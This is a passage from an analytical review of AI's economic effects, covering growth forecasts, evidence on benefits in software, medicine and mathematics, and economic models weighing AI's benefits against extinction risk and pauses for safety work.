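In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence that such an acceleration had already begun. He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which growth rises sharply as improvements in information technology spread through the economy. In his view, the central question is how easily information can replace other inputs.

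In a typical simulation, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 1.25 and lets the technology behind capital improve by 10% a year. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and software, slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus derived six predictions and compared them with the data, and four had the wrong sign. Productivity growth, for example, should have been rising but was falling. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

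That is good evidence that no explosion was under way in the mid-2010s, but weak evidence about the 2030s. One of Nordhaus's tests is whether capital's share of income is heading toward 100%, which it should be if σ is above one, as in his simulation. If σ is below one, the tasks that people still do stay expensive, and capital's share can remain stable while growth speeds up. In one of Jones and Tonetti's cases, it settles at about 36% even though growth explodes. In their slower version, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will, so someone who waits for Nordhaus's tests to turn positive may get very little warning.

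### Why one estimate for the next decade is so small

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. In an article for Fortune (2024), he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, by only 0.66% over ten years. For small changes, the gain is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the cost it saves there. He worked it out as follows:

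1. About 20% of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI could help with or take over.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. This gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI tools cut labor costs by 27% on average in the experiments he reviewed. Labor accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%, the figure he gives in *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*.
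4. The gain is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%. That is less than 0.07% a year.

At least two of these inputs are too low for the AI of 2026. The 20% came from judgments about what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do, and the 27% came largely from people using early AI tools for simple writing and customer service. Working on their own, AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The 23% is probably too low as well. It was based on the costs of computer vision, and the price of running AI at a given level of ability has since fallen steeply. But the 23% also depends on how quickly companies change the way they work, and better models won't necessarily speed that up.

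If AI instead affected 30% of tasks and saved 40% of their cost, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or about 1.1% a year, which would nearly double the average rate of productivity growth since 1950. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel reached an estimate of about 0.7% a year in 2024 by questioning some of Acemoglu's choices. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has predicted a 7% rise in global output over ten years.

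None of these results comes close to explosive growth. The method could hardly produce it, because it counts a one-time saving on existing tasks and leaves out the feedback from AI that speeds up research. Leaving out that feedback made sense for the chatbots of 2023, but it is harder to justify now that AI does a growing share of AI companies' own research.

### What economists and AI researchers forecast

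*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Each person gave an overall forecast of US growth and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts for average yearly growth.

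| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most economists expected AI to advance a good deal, but on average they gave the "rapid" scenario only a 14% chance. They gave a 39% chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. AI seems to have reached roughly that level on software by late 2026, four years early, so the economists probably underestimated how fast it would improve.

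Correcting that mistake would raise their growth forecasts surprisingly little. Even if they became certain of the rapid scenario, their median for the late 2040s would rise by one percentage point. Karger and colleagues calculate that this would still make the American economy 25% larger in 2050. In the bottleneck formula, a 25% gain corresponds to infinite productivity in about 11% of tasks if σ is 0.5 and workers move to other tasks, or in about 41% if σ is 0.3 and they don't. So the economists seem to expect businesses to use only a fraction of what AI can do, even two decades after it has surpassed people at most tasks. In their written explanations, they often cited electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, along with an aging population and shortages of energy and chips.

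Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for growth by 2030. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty within a given scenario, another 16% from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about the technology. The result is limited because two people can imagine very different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and because only a small fraction of the experts the researchers contacted took part.

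It also covers disagreements among economists, but explains less about why some AI researchers expect growth ten times as fast. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of that gap to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. Bayesian Investor puts more weight on how soon automation arrives. These explanations are compatible. A forecast of 30% growth requires AI and robots to take over nearly all essential work, including research, within a couple of decades. Most of the surveyed economists doubt this will happen that soon, even if AI becomes capable of it. Better AI test scores will not settle that disagreement, because it is mostly about how quickly businesses adopt AI and how much the remaining human work holds them back.

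## What the evidence of benefits shows so far

By late 2026 there is some evidence of how much AI's abilities benefit people, and it comes in three grades. Test results show what AI can do when researchers set it a problem. Workplace results show whether people get more done with it. Outcomes for people show whether they end up healthier, richer or with more free time. Large gains on tests often lead to smaller gains in people's lives, so the grade of the evidence matters about as much as the size of the gain.

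### What AI can do in tests

The most striking test results are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several checking programs. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

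Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release.

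These results show that AI can contribute to research at the highest level, but they have done little for anyone outside mathematics so far. Mathematicians had already spent decades working out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and encryption software finds the primes it needs without a proof. Mathematicians also don't yet understand why the hypothesis is true. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematics is also the field where a discovery is closest to a finished product, because a proof is complete once a computer has checked it.

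Tests of AI on medical diagnosis are closer to something people need. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors and decides what to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

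The study used a simulation, with no patients taking part. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes how it worked. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and another language model, the "gatekeeper", reveals only the requested information from the case file. If they order a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if treatment would be much the same as for the true diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.

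The scoring therefore seems sound, but the comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. The journal publishes these cases because they are baffling. A generalist would normally consult specialists about such a patient, but Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. Every patient also had something to diagnose, so the cases can't show how often the system would order needless tests for a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

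Other studies have found smaller gaps. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's o1 model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Because o1 dates from 2024, a current model would probably do better. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a Harvard-led study in which leading models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones. Doctors need that list early, to decide what to test for.

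### What changes at work

The best workplace evidence comes from software, where companies adopted AI early and computers record nearly everything developers do. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomized trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers given access to an early assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, although the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%.

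Later tools can write whole features by themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added. The average developer made about 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

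AI probably caused only part of that. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the effect at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, though both probably miss gains that build up with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. AI also helped much more with code projects started since 2022 (44%) than with older ones (12%), which matters because many large organizations run on old code.

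The developers do not seem to have gamed the target, because the typical pull request got larger and the company didn't have to undo a bigger share of them. But each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. If the unreviewed code contains faults that take years to show up, the true gain is smaller than it looks. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

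More code is useful only if it becomes part of software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on the website GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much more the first group produced with all the AI tools available by 2026.

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
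| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30% because people still had to review the code and manage the launch. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. These findings are some of the first direct evidence for weak links, though they come from one industry.

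The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, developers launched more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the extra apps were poor, or people need time to find good ones. The researchers could not observe software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits may be larger.

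*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than software. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as product designs, animations and data analyses. The projects are real but no client is waiting for the result, so the index is partly a test and partly a measure of real work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the original. The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%.

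The 41.3% pass rate does not apply to all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labor, conversations with a client or a long wait for results, and they cover only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance website. Still, the improvement is very large, and it matters more in practice than the percentages suggest. Suppose a client lets an AI attempt a project that would take a freelancer 11.5 hours, the median in the index, and hires the freelancer only if the AI fails. On average, this saves labor if checking the AI's work takes less than 11.5 hours multiplied by the pass rate. That limit is 17 minutes at a pass rate of 2.5%, which is rarely enough, and four and three-quarter hours at 41.3%. AI can therefore be nearly useless for a kind of work for years and then become worthwhile within months.

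### What has reached people

There is far less evidence about health, income and free time. Some of the best comes from breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

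Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help, because some would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, and in early 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. A difference that small could be chance, but the result suggests that AI saved radiologists a great deal of time without making screening much worse. It will take years to learn whether fewer women die. The software is a specialized image reader, so rules that apply only to the most advanced general models would not affect this benefit.

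Evidence on drugs is at an earlier stage. In 2025, researchers reported a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose both the drug's biological target and the molecule itself. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and a 12-week trial is too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

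Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, had succeeded. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Between 2011 and 2020, about 8% of all drugs that entered human trials won approval. If AI-discovered drugs kept up their phase I and II success rates and did as well as other drugs in later stages, about 18% would win approval. That would more than double the number of approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but the phase II rate is based on only ten drugs, which is too few to rely on.

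AI's effect on income was close to zero when economists last measured it carefully. Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but changed neither average pay nor average hours by more than about 1%. The study covers 2023 and 2024, before capable AI agents existed, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026.

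National productivity statistics are too noisy to show whether AI is raising productivity. Output per hour in the United States fell in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024, and AI had little to do with either change. Even if AI now adds half a percentage point a year to growth, a few years of data would not be enough to distinguish its effect from ordinary swings.

### Why discoveries take years to reach patients

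Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020. American regulators authorized it 11 months later, extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time.

How long a trial takes depends heavily on how well the drug works. To show that a drug prevents heart attacks, for example, researchers have to wait until enough people in the trial have had one. With two equal groups and the usual statistical standards, the number of heart attacks they need is roughly

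$$d = \frac{42}{(\ln h)^2}$$

where $h$ is the hazard with the drug divided by the hazard without it. The table shows how long this takes with 10,000 volunteers if 1% of untreated people have a heart attack each year.

| The drug cuts heart attacks by | Heart attacks needed | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 840 | about 9 years |
| 50% | about 87 | about 14 months |
| 90% | about 8 | about 2 months |

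This supports Amodei's argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that AI could speed them up by finding much better ones. He is probably right, but better drugs can only shorten trials so far. Two months of data cannot reveal a side effect that takes three years to appear, and a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease may have to be given decades before symptoms would start. Regulators also usually need six months to a year to review the results.

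A drug's approval does not guarantee that patients get it. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, mainly in poor countries. Better AI could help with diagnosis and planning there, but clinics would still need funding.

### How dated forecasts have done

Amodei has made some of the boldest claims about health. In the 2024 essay, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means, among other things, a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected such a system in late 2026 or early 2027.

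AI has met part of that definition. It has proved famous theorems and often finishes jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, but it still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes counting the forecast as wrong if, by July 2027, AI obviously cannot run AI research by itself, do nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields, or do the vast majority of remote office jobs.

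The medical half of the prediction implies progress at about ten times the normal pace. American regulators approve around 50 new drugs a year. A rise toward 500 would confirm the prediction, and so would a smaller number of drugs that worked far better than today's. The prediction would have failed if approvals and survival rates still followed the old trend ten years after powerful AI arrived.

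In September 2026, Amodei made a similar claim without the condition. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" (Amodei, 2026). The essay calls for slower AI development, so he evidently does not think the size of the benefit settles how fast to develop AI. The word "could" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. A testable version would be that by September 2036, more than half of the world's ten leading causes of death will have a treatment that gives most patients a nearly normal lifespan.

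The five-year version looks very unlikely. Most of those treatments would have to be in human trials by about 2029, so counting the promising trials that year would nearly settle the question. The ten-year version is hard to rule out if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

Amodei's record on a shorter-term forecast is mixed. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't happened on time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests reached about 90% by spring 2026, so he was roughly half a year early even for a company very enthusiastic about AI. But AI had raised output there by only about 50%. Someone who knew in advance that AI would write 90% of the code would probably have expected a much larger gain.

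Sceptics have made mistakes too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed 16 months later.

In a more recent sceptical forecast, from late 2025, Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. This was partly because it expected AI to speed up AI research greatly only at a higher level of ability, which was further away. Amodei now writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. If he is right, one of the main reasons for the 6% has weakened. The forecast could still be correct, and we will know in July 2027.

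It is at least as easy to overestimate AI as to underestimate it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. The Swedish trial suggests he was partly right about reading images, but radiologists also choose scans, perform procedures and advise other doctors.

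In these cases, the sceptics underestimated how well AI would do in tests, and the enthusiasts overestimated how quickly it would change work. This fits with the gains shrinking between writing code and releasing software, but a handful of well-known forecasts is weak evidence of a general rule.

### A test for benefit claims

Five questions expose most of the weaknesses in a claim about AI's benefits. Amodei's claim about curing diseases shows how they work.

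1. **What is promised?** "Cure most major diseases" could mean that a cure exists in a laboratory, that regulators have approved it, or that far fewer people die. These could be decades apart.
2. **To whom?** Tuberculosis shows that a cure can exist for 70 years without reaching everyone who needs it. A promise to "humanity" is much larger than a promise to patients in rich countries.
3. **By when?** A range of 5 to 10 years is better than no date. It is more useful with an earlier checkpoint, such as the number of promising drugs in human trials in 2029.
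4. **Compared with what?** Medicine was improving before AI. Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Only the cures that AI adds or brings forward count as its benefit.
5. **Which steps remain?** For most of these diseases, researchers still have to find the drug, test it, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it. The steps happen largely in sequence, so a delay to the AI that finds a drug also delays the cure, unless the drug would have had to wait anyway, for example for trial volunteers or a factory.

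## How much an enormous gain is worth

A hundredfold rise in income would make people less than a hundred times better off. The first extra income might pay for a dentist or a warm house, and the last for a third holiday home. Each extra unit of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. So even unlimited output might have limited value.

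### The largest risk worth taking

The speed at which extra consumption loses its value depends on a number that economists write as γ (gamma). If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. The standard formula for a person's well-being, or utility, in a year with consumption $c$ is

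$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \ln c \;\;\text{if } \gamma = 1, \qquad u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} \;\;\text{otherwise.}$$

Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant $\bar{u}$ determines how much better it is to be alive. We can estimate $\bar{u}$ by assuming that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, which is roughly what American policy implies. The value of a statistical life is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. With present consumption set to 1, present utility $u(1)$ is then 6, so $\bar{u}$ is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

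Now suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption to $c$ permanently, but with a one-off probability $p$ of killing everyone first. The gamble is worth taking if $(1-p)\,u(c)$ is more than 6, so the largest acceptable risk is

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{6}{u(c)}.$$

For a tenfold rise with γ at 2, $u(10) = 7 - 1/10 = 6.9$, and $p^*$ is $1 - 6/6.9$, or 13%.

| Consumption rises | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
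|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Without limit | any risk below 100% | 14% | 7.7% |

When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7, because $1/c$ shrinks toward zero as consumption grows. A person with infinite consumption would be only a sixth better off than the average American is now, and almost all of that gain would come from the first tenfold increase in consumption. Unlimited output may therefore have only limited value. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but it rises so slowly that even a millionfold increase in consumption would justify a risk of only 70%.

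For any γ above 1, the largest risk worth taking for infinite consumption is $1/(1+6(\gamma-1))$. Nobody knows γ precisely. British government guidance uses 1 for discounting future benefits and 1.3 for comparing gains to rich and poor people. The largest acceptable risk is 36% if γ is 1.3, but only 14% if γ is 2. A modest disagreement about γ can therefore matter more than whether AI makes people ten times richer or infinitely rich.

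### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the weak-links model, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a journal article in 2024. In the simplest version, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Consumption grows by 10% in each of those years, but each year also carries a fixed hazard of extinction. One more year is worth it as long as the extra growth exceeds the hazard multiplied by the value of a year of life. Society should therefore stop when

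$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, δ is the hazard, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is 6 today. As people get richer, $v(c)$ rises, because another year of a comfortable life becomes more attractive than more comfort. If the hazard is 1% a year, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

| γ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
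|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever the value of γ. With logarithmic utility, raising the hazard by one percentage point therefore changes the best decision from running the AI for 40 years to never using it, and experts disagree about the hazard by much more than one point. Jones made up both hazards for illustration and does not offer the results as advice. He also points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they could reasonably accept a risk that rich people would refuse.

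A second version is closer to the choice people usually have in mind. Society either adopts AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction, or does without it, and the economy grows by 2% a year. Jones also lets AI halve the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
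|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Without longer lives, the limits for infinite consumption are much lower than the 14% and 7.7% in the earlier example, because people would become richer even without AI. AI therefore adds less, and extinction would destroy a better future.

### Why longer lives change the answer

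When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Each addition to consumption is worth less than the last, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Jones says deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units".

A short calculation accounts for most of the effect. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a benefit counts for 1% less with each year of delay. A 1% death rate lowers the value of future years by another 1% annually. If well-being in each year stayed constant, the future would be worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life at today's value. Halving the death rate would raise this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years brings the expected value back to 50, so 25% is the largest risk worth taking for longer lives alone. Jones called this jump "the surprise" in an article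 by SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

The result supports developing AI quickly for the sake of medicine, but it depends on what would happen without AI. Jones assumes the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medical research would halve it anyway, 20 years later than AI would, the same calculation gives a limit of about 8% instead of 25%. The limit would be lower still if specialized AI, such as software that reads breast scans, could deliver part of the gain without the risk of extinction.

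Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and their limits would be lower. But people who care only about their own survival may find his approach about right. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* builds its model on individual life expectancy.

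Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces the death rate. When Jones makes the discount rate slightly negative, with γ at 2 and no change in the death rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more that matters. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure comes largely from population growth, because people keep having children at the same rate while fewer die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

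### Growth without AI, and time for safety work

Jones's simplest model assumes that the economy stops growing once society turns the AI off, and that the AI can't be made safer first. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include growth without AI and a way to make AI safer. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% hazard, and the economy would grow by 2% a year without it, a society with γ close to 1 should run the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and a society with γ at 2 or 3 should never run it. The AI adds only eight percentage points of growth in this case, and each year of running it endangers a future that would have been richer anyway. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI brings 30% growth.

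Houlden's results for a pause give less support to caution. In one test, AI brings 30% growth with a hazard of 1% a year, and a six-month pause for safety work would lower the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is close to 1, and then only if it lowers the hazard to 0.9% or society discounts the future very little. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.3%. In other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

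A more cautious society has less reason to pause because it already plans to stop running the AI early. By Jones's simple rule, a society with γ at 2 would run this AI for only about five years, at a total risk of around 5%. Cutting the hazard by a tenth lowers that risk by half a percentage point, while the pause delays a large gain. A society with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 80 years, at a total risk of 55%, so it gains far more from the same safety work. Real societies, however, might find it very hard to stop early.

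Longer pauses can be worthwhile if they achieve more. Houlden also supposes that the hazard falls by about 10% for each year of pause. With γ close to 1, the best pause is then five years, which cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.6%. With a lower discount rate, it is 13 years, which cuts the hazard to 0.27%. Houlden first found no case for pausing at higher values of γ, but reported a coding error in August 2025. The corrected program identifies worthwhile pauses that the first one missed. All of these results assume that researchers use the time to make AI safer, because waiting alone would achieve nothing.

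Houlden credits the economist Philip Trammell with a more basic objection, that the ceiling on utility may not be fixed. New products can improve life in ways that no amount of money could have bought before. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably have cured. If AI's inventions doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the largest acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 14% to 57%. We can learn little about this by comparing rich and poor people today, because both can buy only what already exists. The case for a very large upside should therefore rest much more on new medicines and new kinds of experience than on growth rates.

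### Infinite value and Pascal's mugging

A limit on how good one life can be does not limit how many lives there are. If AI allowed infinitely many happy people to exist, the total value could be infinite for any γ. The expected value would then be infinite whether the chance of success was 90% or 96%, so it could not be used to compare the two. If an infinite loss were also possible, the expected value would be undefined.

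The same thing can happen when every outcome is finite. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 units, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of gaining 8, and so on forever. The outcomes add +1 and −1 in turn to the expected value, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 without converging.

Very large finite values cause a different problem, known as Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a magical reward the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal goes by expected value, and there is no limit to how good a reward can be, the mugger can name one large enough to justify handing over the wallet. An AI company could similarly argue that releasing a model early has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to 10²⁰ happy lives. The expected gain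 would be 100 million lives, enough to outweigh almost any ordinary objection. An opponent could argue against the release by inventing an equally tiny chance of an equally large disaster.

Pascal's mugging arises only when an argument depends on a probability too small for anyone to estimate. Most warnings about AI don't depend on one. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% in a decade is describing something far more likely than the events people routinely insure their houses against. Many of the promised benefits are fairly likely too.

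### Three replies and what they cost

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why the mugger is hard to refute. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, and then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and will almost certainly die that night. To avoid this, a person must refuse a swap that looks excellent or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

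One reason to refuse is that value has an upper limit, as utility does in Jones's model when γ is above 1. But near the limit, huge gains count for less than trivial losses. Suppose a coin toss gives either ten billion happy years or an hour of misery. If ten billion years is already close to the limit, a person should not accept one extra second of misery on the losing side to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years. And if the limit applies to the world as a whole, the value of helping people today depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) objects that a moral decision could then depend on what life was like in ancient Egypt.

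Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. This fits common sense, but any threshold gives strange results close to it. Beckstead and Thomas show that a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a probability just above it of creating one life. A threshold is also easy to abuse, because people can divide a risk into smaller pieces. A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1 in 36,000 a day. A laboratory that ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 and decided each morning whether to continue would ignore this one every day, and over ten years the total risk would be nearly 10%. People's instincts are not a reliable guide either. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

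Wilkinson accepts that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a certain modest benefit. He calls this view fanaticism and argues that the alternatives are worse. For instance, he thinks that doubling everything at stake in two gambles should not change which one is better, and people who reject fanaticism have to either give up that principle or let tiny differences in probability outweigh enormous differences in value.

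But fanaticism also has absurd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that has reached the end of technological progress and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It would devote nearly all its resources to searching for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and would continue as long as it had any doubt that the search was hopeless. Being unsure about fanaticism offers little protection, because if people weigh moral theories by expected utility, even a small degree of belief in a theory that puts no limit on value makes their choices fanatical.

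None of these replies makes an infinite upside a reason to hurry. A ceiling on value makes the upside finite, and ignoring chances below a threshold removes it if its chance is small enough. A consistent fanatic would prefer a 96% chance of the infinite prize to a 90% chance and accept any finite loss to get it, so they would wait a year for tests that improved the odds.

### The dismal theorem

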